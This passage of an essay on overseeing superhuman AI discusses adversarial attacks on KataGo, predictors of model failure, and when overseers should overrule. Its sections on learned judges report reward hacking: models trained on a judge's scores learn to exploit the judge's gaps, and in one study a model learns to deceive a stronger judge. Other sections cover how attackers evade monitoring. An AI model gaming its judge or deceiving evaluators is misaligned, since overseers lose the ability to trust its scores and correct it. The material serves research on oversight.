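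The reasoning behind the conclusion doesn't depend on the ranking. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model asks it only for arithmetic and always gets a correct answer. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three subjects. If that user asks about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can.

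### Whether errors fall where people expect difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail only on tasks that look hard to people, in which case overseers could check the hard cases and leave the easy ones alone. They tested 32 models from three families, the latest from 2023, on additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. In a first study with human participants, the researchers found measures of difficulty that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carried digits in a sum. They then put every question on a scale from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people expected to fail it.

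Nearly all the models got fewer questions right as the questions got harder, but with few exceptions, they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

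Newer models were also much less likely to decline to answer, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. When a model declines, the overseer at least learns where its ability ends.

In a second study, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely accept a wrong answer. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. People recognised when questions were difficult but still often accepted wrong answers to them. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own field.

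Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and because the examples were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often such models fail. By late 2026 the best models made far fewer mistakes on easy tasks, as the results of Humanity's First Exam show.

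People and models did worse on opposite types of question in that exam, but this result and the finding that difficulty predicts errors can both be true. Kelly and colleagues compared different types of question, while Zhou and colleagues compared easier and harder questions within a task. An overseer can reasonably expect a model to do better on short sums than on long ones, but can't assume that a model that does well at algebra can also count coffee mugs in a picture.

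### Consultants working just outside a model's ability

In these studies, people made predictions or judgments with little at stake. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on what 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did when a model's weakness affected their own work. About half of them developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and those who used the model did clearly better and faster work.

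The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. Pretests had confirmed that GPT-4 would get this task wrong without substantial human guidance. Interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, although a spreadsheet seemed to include everything necessary. The consultants had a reason to try hard because good results could affect their bonuses.

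| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rated coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Most of the consultants could solve the problem on their own, much as most amateur Go players can save the loop, but access to GPT-4 made them less likely to solve it. The graders, who did not know the right answer, found the GPT-4 users' recommendations more coherent, even when comparing only consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. An overseer who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have preferred the groups that made more mistakes.

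The overview consisted of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively. It may have worsened participants' results, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. General instruction in using a tool does not necessarily teach people where it fails.

The experiment included only one task outside GPT-4's ability, which the researchers had chosen for that reason, so it can't show how often such tasks come up. The researchers also didn't ask the consultants whether they expected GPT-4 to fail. Some may have had doubts and used its answer anyway to save time.

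### Automated predictors of failure

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried to use software to predict AI failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple programs to predict whether a particular language model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's text. They paired 41 language models with 12 types of predictor and trained each predictor on exam questions that its model had already attempted.

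They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Most of the 492 combinations scored close to 0.5, and the best scored near 0.7.

The researchers also measured how many questions a user could safely give a model by following the predictor's advice. With the best combinations of predictor and model, a user who tolerated errors in 20% of the accepted answers could give the model a good share of the questions. That share dropped sharply at a tolerance of 10% and was almost zero below 5%. The predictors did even worse on kinds of task they had not been trained on.

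Other methods use information beyond the text. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used the probability a language model assigns to each part of a question. This helped predict errors on idioms and figurative language, where the model may misread the question before it starts to answer.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor, called a linear probe, to predict whether a model would fail on a problem. The probe used the network's internal activity after the model had read the problem but before it began its answer. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

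To estimate roughly what that fall would mean for a user, assume that the probe's ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user sets aside the lowest-rated tenth of problems. This would catch about a third of the failures at low effort but only a fifth at high effort. High effort would still be safer, because the model fails less often and about 7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% at low effort. A more complex predictor recovered much of the loss, scoring 0.76 at high effort.

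How hard people found a problem also became a worse guide to how hard it was for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the probe's difficulty ratings with how hard secondary-school students had found the same problems in a mathematics competition. The correlation fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own ability at a task are comparatively unreliable, and that success on one prediction task often doesn't carry over to another task on the same data. A model's confidence in individual cases was more useful, because models tended to be more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities.

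A single test can be misleading, even on the right task. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of automated medical assessment, ran 12 models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run.

A predictor that learns from a system's record needs examples of the system's failures. One trained on KataGo's ordinary games would have seen hardly any loops of stones captured, so it would have had little chance of learning that loops are dangerous.

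### When an overseer should overrule

Disagreeing with a superhuman system is usually a mistake, even for an overseer who recognises nearly all of its errors. The share of objections that are right depends on three numbers:

```
share right = e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)
```

Here *e* is the fraction of the system's moves that are errors, *h* is the fraction of errors that the overseer objects to, and *f* is the fraction of good moves that the overseer objects to. Suppose 0.1% of moves are errors, and an amateur overseer objects to 95% of the errors but also to 10% of the good moves, because many strong moves look strange to them. The first row of the table shows the result for 100,000 moves, and the other rows show how it changes if the overseer improves in different ways.

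| Overseer | Right objections | Wrong objections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| amateur | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| recognises every error | 100 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| misjudges half as many good moves | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| knows the pattern of the errors | 95 | 50 | 66% |

A moderate gain in the overseer's general skill hardly helps. Their objections are right more often than wrong only if they object to fewer than about one in 1,050 good moves, and a player would probably have to be nearly as strong as KataGo to agree with it that often.

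An overseer who knows the type of failure can reach this level with far less skill. The assumption in the last row is that they object to only 0.05% of good moves. That is plausible for the cyclic attack, because an overseer who objects only when an opponent is surrounding a large loop would rarely object in normal games. Knowing what to look for lets the overseer do part of the imaginary observer's job of choosing the moment.

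The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do much more harm than others. The amateur in the first row makes 105 wrong objections for every right one. Overruling the system would still be worthwhile if preventing an error did more than 105 times as much good as wrongly replacing a good move did harm. This may be true against the cyclic adversary, since KataGo is usually so far ahead that it can make many unnecessary defensive moves and still win. Acting on every objection would be a poor policy for a medical system if each wrong one denied a patient the right treatment.

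The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same and that the overseer always has a better move ready. An attacker raises the error rate. If 1% of moves were errors, about 9% of the amateur's objections would be right. KataGo also often has many turns on which it could save the loop, and the overseer needs to intervene on only one of them.

The last row applies only if every error fits the known pattern. If half the errors came from something else, such as the gift attack, and the overseer watched only for loops, about 49% of their objections would still be right. That would look like a good record for an amateur correcting a superhuman program, but the overseer would miss more than half of the errors and could not tell this from their record of objections.

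## Searching for unknown failures in a system stronger than its overseer

An overseer who knows what kind of error to expect can correct a much stronger system, but somebody has to discover the error first. The Go experiments offer some hope, because they show that a player need not be superhuman to find a flaw in a superhuman one. The program that exposed KataGo's weakness plays at around 17 kyu.

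### What let a weak player expose a strong one

The adversary plays Go badly, but the search that produced it was thorough. The adversary trained on about a million games against KataGo, in conditions that suited this kind of search.

The rules of Go determined who had won each game, so the researchers could reward the adversary for winning without understanding its moves. Their expert worked out the strategy afterwards. The pass attack shows that a computed result is not always enough, because many players refused to count those games as real defeats.

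The researchers could also run KataGo's network as often as they liked, and losing a game had no consequences for them. KataGo stayed frozen, so a trap that worked once would probably work again. Training the adversary took only roughly a tenth of the computing used for KataGo. Finally, KataGo's developers had published its early networks, which gave the adversary opponents it could beat at the start.

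Other tasks meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Task | What settles whether the system failed | Cost of another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| board games | the rules | very low |
| formal proofs | a program that checks every step | low |
| software | tests, which cover only some of the requirements | low |
| medical advice | the patient's health, perhaps months later | high, if real patients follow it |
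| business strategy | results that people may interpret differently | very high |

Whether the system stays frozen depends on who is testing it. A developer can freeze its own model, and anyone can freeze a copy of a model they have downloaded, but an outsider testing an online service has to accept whatever version the company is running. Outsiders would also struggle to pay for a tenth of the computing that goes into a leading language model.

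Adapting a known attack can take much less effort than finding it. FAR.AI, a research organisation where several of the Go researchers worked, reports in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a Go player on its team adapted the cyclic attack to Leela Zero after only a few games of trial and error.

### What a failed search establishes

The nine rounds of attack and defence show how easily a failed attempt to find a weakness can mislead. Tseng and colleagues trained each adversary until it won most of its games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. Anyone who ended the experiment after round 6 could reasonably have concluded that the repairs were starting to work.

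The round 9 adversary, which trained for longer than the others, beat every version of KataGo from the nine rounds, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the versions from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were no more robust than the last one, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck in local minima, meaning ways of playing that no small change would improve, although a very different approach would have worked much better.

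After round 6, the researchers knew only that particular training runs, each with its own starting point and budget, had failed. From this an overseer can learn how much effort the attacker has spent, but not how much a successful attack needs.

The nine rounds also allow a rough estimate of how reassuring a failed search should be. If all nine versions were vulnerable, the method missed a strong attack three times out of nine, so it finds one about two thirds of the time. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that a program has a serious weakness, and one such search fails:

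```
chance of a weakness = 0.9 × 1/3 / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1) = 75%
```

A second failure would lower this estimate to 50%, but only if the two searches were independent. Searches that start from the same adversary can get stuck in the same place, and each adversary in the nine rounds started from the one before. A search from a different starting point is more informative, and the researchers found the gift attack that way. Nine rounds are too few for a precise estimate, and if round 9 had also failed, nobody could have made even this rough one.

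Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can miss a real problem by testing the wrong kind of input, and can also find a failure so rare that it would never come up in practice.

### When the judge is also a learned system

Many tasks have no rules that settle the result, and people are too slow to check every answer, so developers often train a second model to judge the answers. It may be a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's comparisons, or a language model asked for a verdict.

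FAR.AI's essay argues that such a judge has the same problem. Training a system on a judge's scores makes it more likely to do whatever the judge scores highly, including things the judge scores highly by mistake. The training therefore in effect searches for the judge's gaps, even if neither the developers nor the system intend it. This resembles the attack on KataGo, with the judge as the frozen victim and a high score in place of a win.

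The essay calls the judge a "helper" and gives subjective ratings of how likely the main system is to exploit the helper under different plans for making AI safe.

| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores the main system's answers during training | medium | high | high |
| helps people supervise hard tasks, for example through debate | medium | high | high |
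| provides behaviour to imitate | medium | low | low to medium |
| consults copies of itself, and the main system learns to imitate the result | high | low | medium |
| tests or inspects the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

A judge that only inspects the finished system is safer because its verdict does not directly shape the training. But developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system after one failed check. If they keep adjusting the training until the system passes, they are selecting for systems that pass, whether or not they have fixed the fault.

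Recent experiments support the argument, although most used small models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on hard competition mathematics. The training was ordinary, "without adversarial intent", and the only reward was a score from a second model that grades each step of a solution. With one grading model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never went much above 4%. With another, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

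To find out what the first judge was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The test was harsh because the model could solve hardly any of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from.

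Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used easier problems and compared judges of different sizes. The table shows a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) after training with three judges from the same family:

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers it accepted at first | Wrong answers it accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at first | Model's accuracy after training |
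|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The larger judges held up better, but the share of wrong answers accepted by even the largest nearly tripled. The model in training was three to fifteen times smaller than its judges. A weak system's ability to find gaps in a strong one gives overseers hope, but it is therefore also a problem for those who rely on a learned judge.

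The flat accuracy in the last row may not be due to the judge. When Wang rewarded this model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy did not detectably improve either, though a larger model's accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary tests is a poor guide to whether models will learn to exploit it in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges that had marked ordinary answers with 97.9% and 93.3% accuracy. The researchers first taught the models to produce some known exploits occasionally, then trained them against each judge. On hard problems, the models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

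They could also predict which exploit would take over first by multiplying how often the model produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it. The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which an exploit took hold. But this method only ranks flaws that somebody has already listed, so it would not have helped anyone who did not know that KataGo had a problem with loops.

Checking the results with a stronger judge may not be enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to agree with it. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models trained on those scores rose in the small judges' ratings but fell in the large judge's, which would have warned an overseer. When the small judges reasoned first, both ratings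 rose. The researchers had to read the answers to discover that the model had learned to deceive the large judge too. Its answers also did well on a public benchmark that uses a different judge, much as the cyclic attack worked against Go programs from other developers.

FAR.AI's essay acknowledges that more capable systems might become robust without special effort, and Wang's results for larger judges are consistent with this. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. By "solve" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

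### Limiting the training and updating the judge

One reply is to stop training before the system has gone far into the judge's gaps. Researchers had already found that true quality at first rises as training moves a system away from its starting behaviour, and then levels off or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is safe to go. In their simplified model, the possible gain in true quality is at most about

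```
gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))
```

Here K measures how far training may move the system from its starting behaviour, M is the number of human comparisons the judge learned from, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ measures how much answers vary in quality. Once K exceeds log(p × M), further training cannot bring true improvement, but the system can still exploit the judge's mistakes.

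Because of the logarithm, raising this limit takes many more comparisons. If p is 1, then 10,000 comparisons support a K of about 9.2. Doubling K to 18.4 takes 100 million comparisons, and the possible gain rises by only 41%. The formula closely fitted the researchers' experiments, but those used a large AI model in place of human opinion. The limit also assumes that future mistakes resemble those in the experiments, and staying within it means giving up any improvement a better judge would have allowed.

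Another approach is to keep updating the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly collected comparisons of the newest system's answers, retrained the judge on them and trained the system again. Each round reduced exploitation of the judge, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth with every method. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best, much as keeping old games probably helped KataGo.

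Wolf and colleagues themselves ask whether updating solves the problem or only postpones it, and they cite adversarial policies as a reason for doubt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a newer design that uses the system's internal activity to adjust the judge during training, so the system has no fixed target to exploit.

Updating the judge works only if someone notices its new mistakes in time. The FAR.AI essay warns that a system might exploit the judge faster than people can correct it, or might also learn to mislead the people. It suggests periodically returning the system to an earlier version and retraining it with the current judge. The judge would then have to avoid repeating old mistakes, which is easier than never making any. A large difference between the old and new results would also suggest that the system had been exploiting the earlier judge.

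The essay also recommends using several judges that work in different ways, so that one might notice what the others miss. This helps only to the extent that the judges have different gaps, and Liu and colleagues' results show that judges can have the same ones.

### Other responses and what they assume

Developers can also try to manage failures they haven't found. Each approach depends on something that the attack on KataGo called into question:

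| Response | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| forecasting rare failures from ordinary samples | future inputs will resemble the samples |
| proving that small changes can't alter an answer | the original answer is right, and attackers make only small changes |
| restricting use to tested conditions | someone controls which situations arise |
| watching for repeated probing | attackers must practise on the monitored copy |
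| repairing failures quickly | someone notices the first failures, and they do limited harm |

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method gets more from a test than a count of failures. They estimate how likely each question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the model usually behaves well. They then look at how the chance for the riskiest question grows as the set of questions gets larger. If that chance is *p*, then −log *p* tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this example with invented numbers, the factor is two thirds:

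| Number of questions | Chance of failure on the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failure, but the trend suggests that failures would appear with more questions. Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk in 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information.

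*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to measure a small chance that a model will misbehave when asked a single question. The method samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. It can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. But someone must first know which kind of misbehaviour to look for.

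The forecasts, like the rule of three, apply only to inputs like those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model, but the cyclic adversary was trained specifically against KataGo.

Formal guarantees avoid some of this uncertainty. A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter a system's answer to a particular input, whatever method the attacker uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that this does not make the answer correct. A system that gives the same answer to every input would have a guarantee for every input and still be mostly wrong. The original input might also come from an attacker. A guarantee about small changes would help little against an opponent who rearranges the whole board through legal moves.

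Restricting a system to tested conditions works well in small domains. For example, a program can examine every possible game of noughts and crosses and never lose. In larger domains, the restriction helps only if the people who impose it also control what the system encounters. KataGo will rarely encounter a doubtful loop of stones when someone uses it to study professional games, but an operator who lets strangers play against it can't stop them from building one.

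Watching for repeated probing could expose an attacker who is still searching for a weakness, since an adversary that needs a million games should stand out on a monitored service. Monitoring fails if the attacker can practise on a private copy, as is possible with KataGo, or on a similar program. Updating the system during an attack is also risky. FAR.AI warns in an essay that attackers gain some influence over what a system learns if it learns from them.

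Quick repair makes sense in Go because a defeat does little harm and defending against a known attack takes few resources. It is less suitable where the first failure could be disastrous, or where nobody can tell that a failure has happened.

### Failures that nobody provokes

An overseer may reasonably ask whether hidden failures matter if they almost never happen by themselves. A player who studies a game with KataGo loses little if one evaluation is wrong. The FAR.AI essay describes a hypothetical self-driving car that circles the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, which is annoying but doesn't make the car crash.

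The objection is strongest when nothing steers the system towards its weak points and a single failure does limited harm. Its strength also depends on how often people use the system. A failure that happens once in a billion uses will probably never occur in a system that people use a thousand times. But language models answer billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues, so a failure that rare could occur daily.

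A failure's rarity offers much less protection once something selects for that failure. An opponent can do this deliberately, as the cyclic adversary did, and training can do it too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error rare in the original model may become common after developers train the model or select among its outputs.

How rare a failure must be to escape a search depends on how long the search continues. Before Lyu and colleagues taught their model any exploits, only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained one of the types they were studying. Untaught models did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps. In the main runs where an exploit took hold, the judge had first rewarded it at least 234 times. The untaught model would initially have earned fewer than 0.03 such rewards per step, and at that rate would have needed at least 7,800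 steps to collect 234. The exploits were too rare to take hold in 300 steps, but they might have done so in a longer run, or in one with more answers per step.
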